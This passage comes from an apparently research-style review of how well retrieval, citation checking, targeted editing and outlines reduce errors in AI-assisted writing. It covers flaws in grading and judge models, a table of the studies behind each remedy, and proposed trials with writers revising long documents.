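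Like writing assistants, the tests can also fail when text goes missing before it reaches them. Vals AI found that the grading software dropped tracked changes when it opened Word files, so judges had to assess edits to contracts without seeing what the model had inserted or deleted. Harvey has also removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met. People found these faults by examining the grading, which few readers of a leaderboard will do.

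How well a judge agrees with people depends on what it is checking. HalluHard's judge, which had the sources to check against, agreed with people on most claims, but the ConStory-Bench checker missed nearly half of the contradictions planted in stories. Accuracy on single claims is therefore weak evidence that a judge can check a whole book.

The evidence that judges prefer fluent prose is less direct. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 rated damaged documents too highly because they still looked much like the originals. People may make a similar mistake. In the law students' trial, AI made the writing more polished but not consistently more accurate, so a reader who judged mainly by polish would have overestimated the improvement.

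### How researchers tested each remedy

The table covers the main tests of the four remedies. "People" means writers who used the remedy, not specialists who rated the results.

| Remedy | Tasks | Length of text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Legal assignments, cited answers, and reporters' questions about documents | Mostly single answers and short documents | 127 law students; none in the other tests | From 2024 and 2025 |
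| Citation checking | Looking up references, judging claims, and editing emails with warnings | Single references and claims; emails of 100 to 250 words | 35 people editing emails | From 2023 to early 2026 |
| Targeted editing | Editing emails and polishing short essays | Up to about 250 words | 52 people editing emails | GPT-4, from 2023 |
| Outlines and memory | Writing stories and answering questions about novels | Stories of 3,000 to 100,000 words | None | From 2026, mostly smaller models |

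None of these tests used GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Newer models make fewer errors, so a remedy may prevent fewer of them. But the remedy could also work better, because newer models follow instructions more reliably.

Targeted editing has the weakest evidence, although the reasoning behind it is strong. In the InkSync experiment, people whose assistant placed edits directly in the email left slightly fewer typos and informal phrases than people who copied suggestions from a chat, but the difference could be due to chance. The emails were also so short that a full rewrite could do little damage.

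Retrieval has the best trial with people, but much of the other evidence on it covers only the steps before writing. Hagar and colleagues, for instance, assessed the answers a reporter would receive, not the story the reporter would write from them. Researchers have tested outlines and memory on whole novels, but no novelists took part.

### The missing experiments

The most useful addition would be a controlled trial that follows long documents from first draft through several revisions. For example, 120 writers could each draft a 30-page report from the same folder of sources, then revise it five times as new facts arrive, such as two more schools joining a scheme. Researchers would randomly assign each writer one of three setups: an ordinary chat window, targeted edits with tracked changes, or a separate record of facts. They would save every version, have people who know the sources mark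 the errors in the final one, and trace each error back to the version where it first appeared.

Such a trial could show whether a finished text has few errors because the model made few or because the writer caught them, which counting the errors left in the text can't do. Long documents would also give researchers more errors to count. The law students produced only 18 hallucinations in hundreds of assignments, but a 30-page report gives each writer many more chances to make an error or miss one.

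Fiction needs its own version, with novelists continuing a manuscript they know well. Half could give the model the complete text, and half could give it the complete text plus a record of characters and events. The tests of memory systems leave out this comparison. An author might notice a changed eye colour at once and miss a broken timeline, or the reverse, and automated checkers can't show which errors authors notice.

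Two smaller experiments would need no writers. One would have current models revise the same long report ten times, once by rewriting it in full each time and once by replacing only targeted passages, and compare the damage. The other would give judges pairs of texts, a clumsier one that is accurate and a more polished one with three altered figures, and measure how often they choose the inaccurate one.
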